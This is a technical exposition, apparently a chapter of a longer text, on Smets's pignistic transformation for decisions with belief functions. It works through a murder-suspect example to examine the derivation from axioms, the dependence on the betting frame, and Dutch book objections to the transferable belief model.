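Suppose the investigator has only the first witness's testimony, with mass 0.7 on {Phil, Tom} and 0.3 on Ω. A search team has time to search one suspect's home tonight. Searching the killer's home has utility 10, and searching anyone else's has utility 0. To compare the three searches by expected utility, the investigator needs a probability for each suspect. The beliefs in each suspect's guilt can't serve as these probabilities, because all three are 0. Smets proposed the pignistic transformation, a fixed rule for constructing probabilities from masses whenever someone has to make a decision.

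### Two levels

Smets distinguishes a credal level, where people hold and revise beliefs, from a pignistic level, where they use those beliefs to make decisions. At the pignistic level, he accepts the Bayesian argument that choices must be consistent with a probability function, since otherwise a person might accept bets that together guarantee a loss. But people can hold an opinion about a murder without acting on it, so he sees no reason why the probability function they need for decisions should also describe their beliefs.

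He does not think a theory of belief can ignore decisions. Nobody can observe a degree of belief directly, so if the numbers never affected a choice, nobody could assess them. A user of belief functions therefore has to explain how masses lead to actions.

A Bayesian may ask why belief functions are needed if decisions rest on probabilities in the end. Smets raises this question in *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty* (Smets, 2013), which first appeared in 1990, and answers that using belief functions changes decisions once new evidence arrives. The person revises the belief function and then calculates new probabilities from it, which usually gives different results from revising the old probabilities.

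### The formula

The betting probability of an option x is

BetP(x) = Σ m(A) / (|A| × (1 − m(∅))), over all A that contain x,

where |A| is the number of options in A. Leaving aside the correction for the empty set, each focal set's mass is simply divided equally among its members. For the three suspects this gives

BetP(Phil) = BetP(Tom) = 0.7/2 + 0.3/3 = 0.45

BetP(Mary) = 0.3/3 = 0.10.

Searching either man's home has an expected utility of 4.5, compared with 1 for Mary's, so the team should search one of the men's homes, and it doesn't matter which. The betting probability of an event is the sum of its members' betting probabilities, so the investigator would buy or sell a ticket on "a man did it" for 0.90, while believing it only to degree 0.7. When the empty set has no mass, BetP always lies between belief and plausibility, because the credal set contains the distributions produced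 by every way of dividing the masses, including equal division.

The factor 1 − m(∅) matters when the evidence conflicts. When the neighbour said that the killer had red hair, and Mary was the only redhead, the unnormalised masses were 0.42 on the empty set, 0.28 on {Phil, Tom}, 0.18 on {Mary} and 0.12 on Ω. Equal division gives each man 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.18 and Mary 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22. These add up to 0.58, which is 1 − m(∅), so Smets divides them by that total to get about 0.31 for each man and 0.38 for Mary.

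Two earlier pieces of evidence illustrate his answer to the Bayesian. One is Phil's alibi, and the other is the neighbour's alternative statement that the killer was left-handed, like Tom and Mary. The investigator can either revise the masses and then apply BetP, or apply BetP first and revise the probabilities:

| New evidence | Revise masses, then apply BetP | Apply BetP, then revise probabilities |
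|---|---|---|
| Phil's alibi | Tom 0.85, Mary 0.15 | Tom 0.82, Mary 0.18 |
| "Left-handed", 0.6 reliable | Phil 0.18, Tom 0.69, Mary 0.13 | Phil 0.20, Tom 0.65, Mary 0.15 |

(In the last cell, the neighbour's testimony is also converted to probabilities before the two sets are multiplied and rescaled.)

These small differences could change a close decision. Whether the change is an improvement depends on who is right in the earlier dispute about updating, because the 0.85 comes from leaving the witness's reliability at 0.7 after the alibi, which a Bayesian with a prior over the suspects would not do.

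### Deriving the formula from three axioms

Dividing masses equally looks like a convenient convention, but Smets derives it. He assumes that a person's betting probabilities depend only on their belief function over the options, and adds three axioms:

- Linearity: if one belief function is a weighted average of two others, its betting probabilities are the same weighted average of theirs.
- Impossible event: an impossible option has betting probability 0.
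- Anonymity: relabelling the options relabels their betting probabilities and changes nothing else.

In symbols, writing Γ for the transformation, linearity requires

Γ(α Bel₁ + (1 − α) Bel₂) = α Γ(Bel₁) + (1 − α) Γ(Bel₂), for every α from 0 to 1.

The proof uses the fact that any belief function is a weighted average of simple ones, each with all its mass on a single set. The investigator's belief function, for example, is 0.7 times that of someone who is certain only that the killer is Phil or Tom, plus 0.3 times the vacuous belief function. By linearity, we only need to find the betting probabilities for these two simple cases and average them with the same weights.

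If someone has mass 1 on {Phil, Tom}, Mary's guilt is impossible, so her betting probability is 0. Swapping the names of Phil and Tom leaves the belief function unchanged, so by anonymity they have the same betting probability, which must be 1/2 because the probabilities sum to 1. With mass 1 on Ω, the same reasoning gives each suspect 1/3. Averaging the two cases, weighted by their masses, gives 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 again. The argument works for any number of options.

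The derivation does not cover the correction for the empty set, because dividing by 1 − m(∅) is not linear. Suppose one belief function has mass 0.5 on {Phil} and 0.5 on the empty set, and another has mass 1 on {Tom}. After the correction, the first gives Phil probability 1 and the second gives him 0. Linearity would require their even mixture to give him 1/2, but the formula gives 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. So the derivation applies once no mass remains on the empty set, and removing that mass by rescaling is a separate decision.

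The 1990 derivation is more general because Smets assumes only that beliefs mix in certain ways and that a measure of belief never gives a proposition a lower value than it gives a more specific one. The result is the same whether one starts from belief or plausibility, and users of possibility theory or lower probabilities could adopt it too.

### The friend and the drink

The derivation of the pignistic transformation relies mainly on the linearity axiom, which Smets defends with an example. A host has two friends, G and J, who will toss a fair coin to decide which of them visits tonight. The host can buy only one drink (coke, wine or beer) and wants to buy the one the visitor would like. The host has a belief function about each friend's choice.

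The host can work out the probabilities in two ways. One is to apply the transformation to each friend's belief function and average the results, since each friend has a probability of 1/2 of coming. The other is to average the two belief functions first, which gives a belief function about the visitor's drink, and then apply the transformation once. It would be odd if the host bought a different drink depending on the order of these steps, so Smets requires the two answers to agree.

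Suppose the host is sure that G wants coke or wine, and has mass 0.4 on beer and 0.6 on all three drinks for J:

| | Coke | Wine | Beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetP for G | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| BetP for J | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Average of the two | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| BetP from the averaged belief function | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Other rules can fail this test. If the host instead rescaled the drinks' plausibilities to sum to 1, beer would get a probability of about 0.227 by the first route and 0.238 by the second.

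### Whether expected utility compels the rule

Smets (2005) argues that linearity is not ad hoc, and that anyone who accepts expected utility theory must accept it too. In his annotated list of publications, *Papers on Belief Functions and Uncertainty*, Smets says the 2005 paper proves that the transformation is "compulsory".

Expected utility requires only part of linearity. If the host has one probability of beer given that G comes and another given that J comes, the probability of beer tonight has to be the average of the two. But linearity also implies that the host could have got the same answer from the averaged belief function, without knowing about the coin or the two friends. That follows only if the belief function contains everything relevant to the bet. Smets can hardly deny this premise, since he takes a belief function to express a person's whole opinion, but it comes from his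 theory of belief and not from expected utility.

The argument also assumes that the host will act on a single probability function. Jean-Yves Jaffray did not assume this. Giang and Shenoy (2012) report in *Decision Making with Partially Consonant Belief Functions* that he applied the classical axioms of utility theory, with some additions, directly to belief functions and reached a different rule. It values an act by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utilities over the credal set. This rule also respects mixtures, so a host who followed it would value each drink consistently by either route, but it does not give probabilities to the drinks. Coherence about coin tosses is therefore not enough to derive BetP from belief functions.

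Even with both premises granted, linearity leaves the shares open. Suppose that whenever Phil belongs to a focal set, the investigator gives him twice the share of any other member. The 0.7 on {Phil, Tom} is then divided 2:1, and the 0.3 on Ω is divided 2:1:1, so that

Phil gets 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/2 ≈ 0.617,

Tom gets about 0.308, and Mary gets 0.075. This rule satisfies linearity and the impossible-event axiom, and only anonymity excludes it. Smets calls the last two axioms technical and hardly open to argument, but a Bayesian who had reason to suspect Phil would dispute anonymity. Smets could answer that such a reason is evidence, and that the investigator should have included it in the masses. That is a fair answer, but the equal shares then come from a judgement about how to treat options that the evidence does not separate, which expected utility theory does not settle.

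### An average over orderings

Game theorists know the same formula as the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley proposed it as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. The members arrive one at a time, and each receives the amount they add to what the group can earn. A member's Shapley value is their average payment over all possible orders of arrival.

Here the members are suspects, and the group's earnings are the belief that the killer is among those who have arrived. If Phil arrives first, the belief stays at 0. When Tom joins him it rises to 0.7, and when Mary completes the group it rises to 1. There are six orders in all:

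| Order of arrival | Phil | Tom | Mary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phil, Tom, Mary | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Phil, Mary, Tom | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tom, Phil, Mary | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Tom, Mary, Phil | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mary, Phil, Tom | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mary, Tom, Phil | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

In each order of arrival, a set's mass goes to the member that arrives last, because its arrival completes the set. Each member arrives last in the same fraction of orders, so averaging over all orders divides the mass equally among the members.

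Each of the six rows is a probability function, and together they include all the corners (extreme points) of the credal set. Cuzzolin (2009), in *Credal semantics of Bayesian transformations*, gives the general formula, with one corner for each ordering, though different orderings may give the same corner. (He assigns the mass to the first member in the list, which produces the same corners in reverse order.) BetP is therefore the average of the corners, with each counted as many times as it appears.

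Cuzzolin and others also describe BetP as the "centre of mass" of the credal set, which is misleading. In the murder case, the credal set is a four-sided region containing every probability function that gives Mary at most 0.3. The region is wider where Mary's probability is low, because there is more left to divide between the two men. Its centre of area gives her

∫ x(1 − x) dx / ∫ (1 − x) dx, both from 0 to 0.3, = 0.036 / 0.255 ≈ 0.141,

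and about 0.429 to each man. Averaging the four distinct corners, without counting repeats, would give her 0.15. Only the average over all six orderings gives 0.10. With just two options the credal set is an interval, and all three methods give its midpoint.

Smets himself would use the centre of area when someone knows that a chance process will select the outcome, but knows only that its probabilities lie within a certain set. In *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities*, Smets (2013) argues that this person should apply the transformation to a larger frame, which includes the unknown chances as well as the outcomes. The resulting betting probabilities are exactly the centre of area. If a lottery had picked the killer, and the investigator knew only that it gave Mary a chance of 0.3 or less, her betting probability would be 0.141. The investigator in the murder case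 knows of no such lottery, so her betting probability is 0.10. The same credal set can thus go with different betting probabilities, which is one reason why Smets objects to treating a belief function as a description of an unknown probability.

### What a bet on Mary is worth

The formula divides by the number of options in a set, so somebody has to decide what counts as one option. Smets calls the list of options the betting frame, and treats two possibilities as separate options only if a bettor could put different stakes on them.

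Suppose a bookmaker takes bets only on the killer's sex. Phil and Tom are then a single option, "a man". The mass of 0.7 is on that option, the other 0.3 is on the whole frame, and

BetP(a man) = 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85 and BetP(a woman) = 0.3/2 = 0.15.

Mary is the only woman on the list, so "a woman did it" is true exactly when "Mary did it" is true. Belief is 0 and plausibility is 0.3 whether the options are a man and a woman or the three suspects, but the betting probability is 0.15 in the first case and 0.10 in the second.

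The Bayesian got the same two figures for Mary by spreading the prior over the sexes or over the names. But a Bayesian chooses one prior and keeps it, while BetP changes with the bets on offer. Suppose a ticket on "a woman did it" costs 0.12. If the only other ticket is on "a man", the investigator should buy the ticket on "a woman", because it is worth 0.15. If the bookmaker then starts selling separate tickets on Phil and Tom, the betting frame has three options and the ticket on "a woman" is worth 0.10. The investigator should now refuse it, even though the bookmaker may know nothing about the murder and the investigator may not want either new ticket.

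This is awkward for anyone who relies on expected utility theory, in which adding options that nobody takes should not change the value of the old ones. Smets can reply that a betting probability is a tool for one decision, so it can differ between decisions without contradiction. The investigator never has two prices for Mary at once, since a person who can bet on both sex and name has the three-option frame. But the reply doesn't explain why the betting probability used to value this ticket should depend on which other tickets are for sale.

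### The guard's two alarms

Smets sees the dependence on the frame as an advantage and gives an example. A guard in a power plant finds that two alarms he has never heard of are on. According to the instruction book, the first alarm means circuit C is in state C1 or C2, and the second means circuit D is in state D1, D2 or D3. The guard knows nothing else about either circuit, so both his belief functions are vacuous, and his betting probabilities are 1/2 for C1 and 1/3 for D1.

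On the next page, the guard reads that C is in state C1 if and only if D is in state D1. In the transferable belief model, his beliefs don't need to change. Equivalent propositions must have equal beliefs, and his beliefs in C1 and D1 were already both 0. The two betting probabilities differ because the betting frames differ. Smets says that a Bayesian guard has a problem. He gave 1/2 to C1 and 1/3 to D1, but must now give them the same probability, and there seems to be no reason to change one figure and not the other.

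A Bayesian who had joint probabilities for the two circuits can answer by ordinary conditioning, although the example was meant to show that he would not know what to do. If he treated the circuits as independent, each of the six combinations had probability 1/6. The new information rules out three of them: C1 with D2, C1 with D3, and C2 with D1. The remaining three have probability 1/3 each, so C1 falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and D1 stays at 1/3. This result depends on the assumption of independence and on the two uniform distributions, for which the guard had no evidence.

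Suppose Smets's guard should shut the plant down if the probability of C1 is above 0.4. He would shut it down if he used the figure for C1 and keep it running if he used the figure for D1, even though he knows that the two states always occur together. The definition of the betting frame settles which figure he should use. If every available action has the same consequences in D2 and D3, they count as one option, so there are two options and the probability is 1/2. If some available action would work in D2 but not in D3, there are three options and the probability is 1/3. The guard's decision is therefore determinate, but it can depend on whether he has, say, a repair kit that would only be useful in D2.

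### Trying every frame

Wilson (1993), in *Decision-making with belief functions and pignistic probabilities*, points out that the choice of frame is often largely arbitrary, and proposes considering every refinement of it. A refinement splits some of the options into finer ones. For example, the bookmaker could replace the ticket on Mary with ten tickets, one for each of ten motives she might have had. If no evidence bears on the motives, the masses stay on the corresponding larger sets, but Mary now accounts for ten of the twelve options in Ω. Splitting the men instead has the opposite effect:

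| Options on which one can bet | BetP that Mary did it |
|---|---|
| Phil, Tom, and Mary with each of 100 motives | 0.3 × 100/102 ≈ 0.294 |
| Phil, Tom, and Mary with each of 10 motives | 0.3 × 10/12 = 0.25 |
| Phil, Tom, Mary | 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.10 |
| Each man with each of 10 motives, and Mary | 0.3 × 1/21 ≈ 0.014 |

With enough splitting, her betting probability can come arbitrarily close to her belief, 0, or her plausibility, 0.3. Splitting the options in different proportions can also bring the whole betting probability function arbitrarily close to any member of the credal set. Wilson's main result is that considering all refinements and the decisions they lead to is equivalent to the standard approach to decisions with belief functions, which uses the lower and upper bounds.

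Smets welcomes this result because it gives the credal set a meaning in his theory without assuming an unknown true probability. The set contains all the betting probabilities that a person with these beliefs could have, depending on the betting frame. He starts with the belief function and gets the credal set as a by-product, while people who interpret belief functions as lower probabilities start with the credal set and derive the belief function from it.

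But the result also limits what BetP can do. It gives a single probability for Mary when the investigator knows exactly which options are on offer. Without a good reason to prefer any list of options, the investigator is left with every value between 0 and 0.3, and could have used the bounds without computing BetP.

### The return of the principle of indifference

Giang and Shenoy object that the pignistic transformation applies the principle of indifference (also called the principle of insufficient reason) to every focal set with more than one member. They find it ironic that people who adopted belief functions to avoid this ad hoc principle end up using it.

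They note that Smets has argued otherwise, presumably because he derives the equal shares instead of assuming them, but the derivation doesn't really resolve their objection. For two options that are interchangeable given the evidence, anonymity requires equal betting probabilities, as does the principle of indifference. Smets himself called the result the "generalized insufficient reason principle" in 1990, and presented his axioms as the justification that earlier proposals of the rule had lacked.

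The objection is strongest when someone must decide on the present evidence. If Sophia uses belief functions, her beliefs about the unknown wine and the fair coin differ, but BetP gives 0.5 in both cases, so she would pay the same for either ticket. In Ellsberg's urn, BetP is 1/3 for each colour, so a bet on red, whose proportion is known, is worth as much as a bet on yellow. Giang and Shenoy point out that this does not explain why many people prefer to bet on red. Smets wanted a rule for rational decisions, not a description of what people do, but BetP also gives no support to the view that preferring red is reasonable.

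Smets's best defence is that indifference affects only the bet. A Bayesian who spreads a prior evenly must start every later calculation from that prior. A user of belief functions returns to the masses after betting, and these still show how much of the 0.5 came from evidence. Skyrms and Leitgeb's reply on behalf of Bayesians similarly relied on how a person responds to new evidence.

The responses differ between the two theories, however. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and nothing is known about the other. Someone tosses each coin once, and a witness who is 0.7 reliable reports heads both times. For the unknown coin, the masses become 0.7 on heads and 0.3 on {heads, tails}, so BetP(heads) is 0.85. For the fair coin, Dempster's rule gives heads a probability of 0.5 / 0.65 ≈ 0.77. A Bayesian who starts at 0.5 for both coins and trusts the witness equally about each reaches the same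 probability for both.

Here, at least, belief functions lead to different bets after the same evidence, as Smets said they would. The difference comes from the witness's reliability. With the fair coin, Dempster's rule discards the cases in which the witness is reliable and the coin landed tails, which lowers that reliability from 0.7 to about 0.54. With the mystery coin, it discards nothing, so the reliability stays at 0.7. But it is hard to see why knowing that a coin is fair should make anyone trust the witness less.

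## Whether an agent who bets this way can be made to lose for certain

Smets uses probabilities for betting because a bookmaker can make an agent lose for certain if the agent's prices break the laws of probability. BetP prevents this at any one moment, as long as the list of options stays fixed. But an agent who revises masses by Dempster's rule and then recalculates BetP can still accept bets at different times that together guarantee a loss.

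### The argument for additive prices

Suppose the investigator used beliefs as prices: 0.70 for a ticket that pays 1 if a man did it, and 0 for a ticket that pays 1 if Mary did. A bookmaker could buy both for 0.70 and collect 1 whoever the killer is. If the investigator instead used plausibilities, 1 and 0.30, the bookmaker could sell both tickets for 1.30 and pay out 1.

The general argument concerns any A and B that can't both be true. Let the agent's prices be p for a ticket on A, q for B and r for "A or B". If r is less than p + q, the bookmaker sells the agent tickets on A and on B and buys one on "A or B". The pay-offs always cancel, so the agent loses p + q − r. If r is greater than p + q, the bookmaker reverses these trades. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, each bet is fair by the agent's own prices, yet together they guarantee a loss.

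To get from prices to beliefs, the argument must assume that an agent's degrees of belief are linked to the odds at which they bet. Smets denies this for beliefs that nobody is acting on. The argument also assumes, less obviously, that the agent will buy and sell at the same price. *Coherence in the aggregate* (Flaminio, Godo and Hosni, 2014) points out that in de Finetti's version, the agent publishes prices and an opponent chooses the stakes. The opponent can force the agent to swap sides by choosing negative stakes.

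In *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions*, Kerkvliet and Meester (2018) call an agent coherent if the agent accepts any bet that is sure to win, ignores the size of the stakes, and accepts two bets together whenever each is acceptable alone. They show that no coherent agent can suffer a sure loss, but that the agent's prices form a probability function only if every ticket has the same buying and selling price. An investigator who would buy a ticket on "a man did it" for 0.70 and sell one only for 1 is therefore safe from a sure loss. The Dutch book argument supports additivity only for people who must buy and sell at the same price, a requirement Smets accepts for BetP.

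### One moment and one list of options

At BetP prices, every bet has an expected gain of zero under BetP, and so does any collection of bets. A collection that lost money in every case would have a negative expected gain, so no Dutch book exists against someone who takes all their prices from one BetP function.

An agent who accepts prices from two different betting frames can lose for certain. A ticket on "a woman" is worth 0.15 when one can bet only on the killer's sex. Someone who bought it at that price, along with tickets on Phil and Tom at 0.45 each, would spend 1.05 and receive exactly 1.

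Smets and Robert Kennes discuss a similar case in *The Transferable Belief Model* (Smets and Kennes, 2008), a 1994 article that Yager and Liu (2007) reprinted in *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions*. As with the guard's two alarms, one list has two options (A1 and A2), another has three (B1, B2 and B3), and the agent knows nothing about either. The agent would pay 0.45 for a ticket on A1, whose BetP is 1/2, and 0.60 for a ticket on "B2 or B3", whose BetP is 2/3. The agent then learns that A1 is equivalent to B1, so exactly one of the tickets will pay, but together they cost 1.05.

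Smets and Kennes answer that an agent who knows about the equivalence must settle the betting frame before buying any tickets, and will then refuse the ticket on "B2 or B3" if the frame has two options, or the ticket on A1 if it has three. An agent who bought both tickets before learning of the equivalence was just unlucky, and the same could have happened to a Bayesian.

This works when the bookmaker offers both tickets at once, but not necessarily when one offer follows the other. Suppose a bookmaker takes bets only on the killer's sex and sells the investigator a ticket on "a woman" for 0.15. The next day the bookmaker unexpectedly opens separate betting on Phil and Tom and sells the investigator a ticket on each for 0.45. The investigator used the correct frame both times and learned nothing about the murder in between, but has still lost 0.05. To be safe, the investigator would have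 to know on the first day every bet anyone might offer later.

### A sure loss after Phil's alibi

A bookmaker can also exploit the investigator's updating, even when nothing about the options comes as a surprise. Before the alibi, BetP is 0.45 each for Tom and Phil and 0.10 for Mary. A ticket that pays 1 if Tom did it, and is refunded if Phil did, has a fair price of 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.818. The investigator can't avoid such bets by refusing to bet conditionally, because ordinary tickets can reproduce this one. A ticket on Tom plus 0.818 of a ticket on Phil costs 0.818 and pays 1 if Tom did it, 0.818 if Phil did, and nothing if Mary did.

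Once the alibi clears Phil, the investigator's price for Tom is 0.85, because Dempster's rule leaves the witness's reliability at 0.7 where Bayes' rule would lower it. The bookmaker can therefore buy at 0.818 and sell at 0.85. This yields 0.0318 if Phil is innocent and nothing if he is guilty, so the bookmaker adds a small side bet to spread the profit over both cases:

1. Before the alibi, the investigator sells the conditional ticket on Tom for 0.8182.
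2. Also before the alibi, the investigator pays 0.0175 for a ticket that pays 0.0318 if Phil is innocent. This is a fair price, because the probability of his innocence is 0.55.
3. If the alibi clears Phil, the investigator buys an ordinary ticket on Tom for 0.85.

The investigator's gains and losses are:

| Bet | Phil did it | Tom did it | Mary did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sell the conditional ticket on Tom | 0 | −0.1818 | +0.8182 |
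| 2. Buy the ticket on Phil's innocence | −0.0175 | +0.0143 | +0.0143 |
| 3. Buy the ordinary ticket on Tom | no bet | +0.1500 | −0.8500 |
| Total | −0.0175 | −0.0175 | −0.0175 |

With a ticket worth 1,000 instead of 1, the investigator would lose 17.50 whoever the killer was. The bookmaker can also give up part of this profit as a bonus, so the investigator strictly prefers to accept each bet.

To guarantee a profit, the bookmaker must know in advance how the investigator will update. If the price of Tom's ticket fell to 0.80 after the alibi, the same three bets would earn the investigator 0.0325 whenever Phil was innocent. According to *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that someone whose new degrees of belief form a probability function is safe from a sure loss, even if they did not reach them by Bayes' rule. The sure loss arises only for someone who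 follows a rule fixed in advance. Users of the transferable belief model follow such a rule, so Hacking's point does not apply to them.

A sure loss also requires that the investigator be certain to learn of Phil's innocence if he is innocent. If Mary did it and nobody ever clears Phil, the third bet never takes place and the investigator ends up 0.8325 ahead. The comparison with Bayes' rule also depends on this assumption. Suppose the investigator thought Phil's alibi would certainly come to light if Tom was guilty, but only with probability 0.79 if Mary was. Bayes' rule would then also give Tom a probability of 0.85 when the alibi appeared.

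Catonini and Lanzani (2022) consider an agent who is offered a bet after every discovery. They prove that the agent can avoid a sure loss if and only if the agent updates from previous beliefs by Bayes' rule, even if the agent's statistical model is misspecified.

The loss shows that the investigator's two prices are inconsistent, but it doesn't show which one is wrong. The Bayesian with a uniform prior who thought that an unreliable witness says "a man" half the time gave each man about 0.459 and Mary 0.081. That person's price for Tom, conditional on Phil's innocence, was already 0.85 before the alibi, so the bookmaker cannot force a loss. A price of 0.85 could therefore be a good one after the alibi, but not for someone who gave Mary 0.10 beforehand.

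### What Smets and his critics disagree about

Smets gave his answer in the title of a 1993 workshop paper, which begins *No Dutch Book can be built against the TBM* (the transferable belief model). In the rest of the title, he acknowledges that the model does not update by Bayes' rule. Smets and Kennes defend the same conclusion by distinguishing two kinds of conditioning. If a bet will be cancelled if A turns out false, the agent computes BetP from the present masses and then conditions it by Bayes' rule. If the agent has learned that A is true, they first revise the masses by Dempster's rule and then compute BetP. In this theory, 0.818 and 0.85 are therefore correct answers to different questions.

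Smets and Kennes cite Frank Ramsey, who noted in 1931 that the odds at which someone would now bet on P, if the bet is valid only when Q is true, need not match their belief in P after learning Q. They argue that a bookmaker can't build a Dutch book from this difference, because once the agent knows a fact, no set of bets can treat it as known in some cases and unknown in others.

The disputed premise is that bets accepted before and after a discovery belong to one set. Smets and Kennes are right about the bets on offer at any one moment. But the first two bets in the table remain in force after the alibi, and the investigator must settle all three. No one ever treats Phil's innocence as both known and unknown. Ramsey's remark does not help much either. He was describing how learning Q might, for psychological reasons, alter a person's whole system of beliefs. A bookmaker could not plan around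 such an unforeseen change, but can plan around Dempster's rule.

An investigator who foresaw the third bet could avoid the loss by refusing the first two. But then 0.818 would no longer be a price at which the investigator was willing to trade, so BetP would no longer serve the purpose for which Smets introduced it.

Smets and Kennes's main example allows a larger sure loss. A crime boss throws a die to choose Mr Jones's killer. An even number means Mary, and an odd number means Peter or Paul, but nobody knows how the boss would choose between the two men. This puts mass 0.5 on {Mary} and 0.5 on {Peter, Paul}. Peter will go to the police station for an alibi if and only if the boss does not choose him, so the judge will certainly find out whether Peter is innocent. Before learning whether Peter went, a judge who uses BetP prices a ticket on Paul, conditional on Peter's innocence, at 1/3.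 After learning that he went, the judge prices it at 1/2. A bookmaker who buys at the first price, sells at the second and adds a side bet on Peter's innocence gains (1/2 − 1/3) × 0.75 = 0.125 per ticket, about seven times as much as in Phil's case. For the bookmaker to have no unfair advantage, the judge must know about Peter's plan when making the first bets.

In 1998, Snow argued against Smets and Kennes in *The Vulnerability of the Transferable Belief Model to Dutch Books*. Zhou and Feng, in *Extend Transferable Belief Models with Probabilistic Priors*, accept that the model is vulnerable and attribute this to its separation of betting from believing. They repair the model by adding a prior probability function over the options. When someone learns that C is true, each focal set passes on only part of its mass, in proportion to the share of the set's prior probability that lies inside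 C. They prove that conditioning the masses and then applying their generalised version of BetP gives the same probabilities as applying it first and then using Bayes' rule.

If the investigator has a uniform prior and uses the original masses for decisions, Phil's alibi moves half of the 0.7 on {Phil, Tom} to {Tom} and two thirds of the 0.3 on Ω to {Tom, Mary}. After rescaling, {Tom} has mass 0.636 and {Tom, Mary} has 0.364, so Tom's betting probability is 0.818 and the sure loss disappears. The 0.636 is also the Bayesian's lowered probability that the witness was reliable. This repair requires the prior that belief functions were supposed to make unnecessary, and it makes the investigator's bets Bayesian.

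### Belief as a buying price

Kerkvliet and Meester connect beliefs to bets without using BetP. They define an agent's degree of belief in A as the highest price the agent would pay for a ticket on A. Coherence alone also permits buying prices that no belief function reproduces, such as those of someone who knows only that no suspect has a probability above 1/2. They therefore add a condition called B-consistency, and prove that the buying prices for tickets are then exactly the belief functions. This result answers critics who reject any theory of uncertainty that lacks a betting interpretation, but it does not defend Dempster's rule of combination, which Kerkvliet and Meester leave out of their theory.

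With separate buying and selling prices, the investigator in the murder case no longer faces a sure loss, even if he or she updates by Dempster's rule. The uniform-prior Bayesian's prices lie between the investigator's buying and selling prices both before and after the alibi, and no bookmaker can make that Bayesian lose for certain. The bookmaker could profit earlier only because BetP set a single price for both buying and selling.

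But there is not always a gap. In the three prisoners puzzle, Dempster's rule raises both of Adam's prices for a ticket on his own pardon from 1/3 to 1/2, whichever name he hears. A bookmaker can buy the ticket from him for 1/3 before he hears the name and sell it back for 1/2 afterwards. Adam loses 1/6 in every case, and the bookmaker does not need a side bet.

Arnborg and Sjödin (2015), in *What is the plausibility of probability?*, report a related result by Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers that standard Dempster-Shafer measures are coherent if and only if some degrees of belief may be incomparable. Smets can't easily use this defence, because his axioms make all beliefs comparable.

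### Tickets that pay only on proof

Jaffray kept a single price for buying and selling tickets but changed when they pay. As Flaminio and colleagues explain, a ticket on A pays in his version only if the facts eventually learned imply A. A reward for proving who committed a crime works similarly. Jaffray showed that an agent's prices for such tickets avoid a sure loss exactly when they can be extended to a belief function.

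The investigator can now sell a ticket on "a man did it" for 0.70 and one on "Mary did it" for 0 without being certain to lose. If the police establish the killer's sex, one ticket pays and the investigator loses 0.30. If they never do, neither pays, and the investigator keeps the 0.70. Prices set by Bel avoid certain loss for the same reason as prices set by BetP. We can treat m(B) as the probability that B is exactly what the police will establish, so Bel(A) is both the price of a ticket on A and the probability that it will pay. With tickets priced this way, every bet has an expected gain of zero, so no collection of bets can lose in every case.

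This is a real defence of belief functions as betting prices, but only for bets on what someone will be able to prove. It supports Pearl's view that Bel is the probability of a proof, but it does not set a price for a ticket that pays if Tom did it, whether or not anyone can prove it. Gil Sanchez, Gyenis and Wroński (2022) also doubt that the usual notions of a bet and a Dutch book are much use outside classical logic. Jaffray's tickets depart from the classical pattern because a ticket on A and a ticket on not-A may both fail to pay.

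### Scoring beliefs for accuracy

Another defence of probability replaces bets with a penalty for inaccuracy. A proposition has the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and the penalty is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the agent's degrees of belief. If other degrees of belief would get a lower penalty whatever the truth is, the agent seems to have a reason to change.

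Beliefs of 0.7 in "a man did it" and 0 in "Mary did it" fail this test. Beliefs of 0.85 and 0.15, which are also the BetP values when those are the only two options, do better whoever the killer is. Petturiti and Vantaggi (2021), in *How to assess coherent beliefs*, change the test as Jaffray changed the bets. A proposition gets the value 1 only if what comes to light implies it, so both propositions get 0 if nothing does:

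| What comes to light | Penalty for 0.7 and 0 | Penalty for 0.85 and 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| A man did it | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| Mary did it | 1.490 | 1.445 |
| Neither | 0.490 | 0.745 |

The probabilities no longer do best in every row, and no other pair of numbers does either. The test still rules out some beliefs, such as degrees of 0.7 and 0.5, which do worse than 0.6 and 0.4 in all three rows.

Petturiti and Vantaggi prove that this test is equivalent to four other conditions. One is Jaffray's requirement that the prices allow no Dutch book. The other three are ways of stating that the agent's numbers can be extended to a belief function, and a reader can check one of these by solving a system of linear equations for the masses. If the full truth always becomes known, the conditions reduce to the ordinary ones for probability.

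A Bayesian will object to the last row of the table. Even if nobody ever discovers the killer's sex, one of the two propositions is true, and the revised test penalises a person for believing it. This penalty is reasonable if a degree of belief should measure how far the evidence establishes a proposition, but not if it should be as close as possible to the truth.

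## Other ways to decide with a belief function

The bookmaker could profit from Phil's alibi because the order in which the investigator applies BetP and Dempster's rule changes the result. A rival transformation gives the same result in either order but creates other problems. Some methods don't produce a probability function, and let the decision depend on the gap between belief and plausibility.

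### Rescaling the plausibilities

The plausibility transformation divides the plausibility of each single possibility by the total:

PlP(x) = Pl({x}) / Σ Pl({y}), summed over all y in Ω.

Phil and Tom each have plausibility 1, and Mary has 0.3. Dividing by the sum, 2.3, gives Phil and Tom a probability of 0.435 each and Mary 0.130. Once Phil is cleared, Bayes' rule gives Tom 0.435 / 0.565 = 0.769. Updating the masses first leaves Tom with plausibility 1 and Mary with 0.3, which also gives Tom 1 / 1.3 = 0.769. The investigator's price for a bet on Tom, conditional on Phil's innocence, is therefore the same before and after the alibi, so the bookmaker's three bets no longer work.

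Frans Voorbraak proved in 1989 that normalizing the plausibilities of single possibilities before or after combining evidence with Dempster's rule gives the same probabilities. Dempster's rule multiplies commonalities, and the commonality of a single possibility equals its plausibility, so these plausibilities multiply just as likelihoods do in Bayes' rule.

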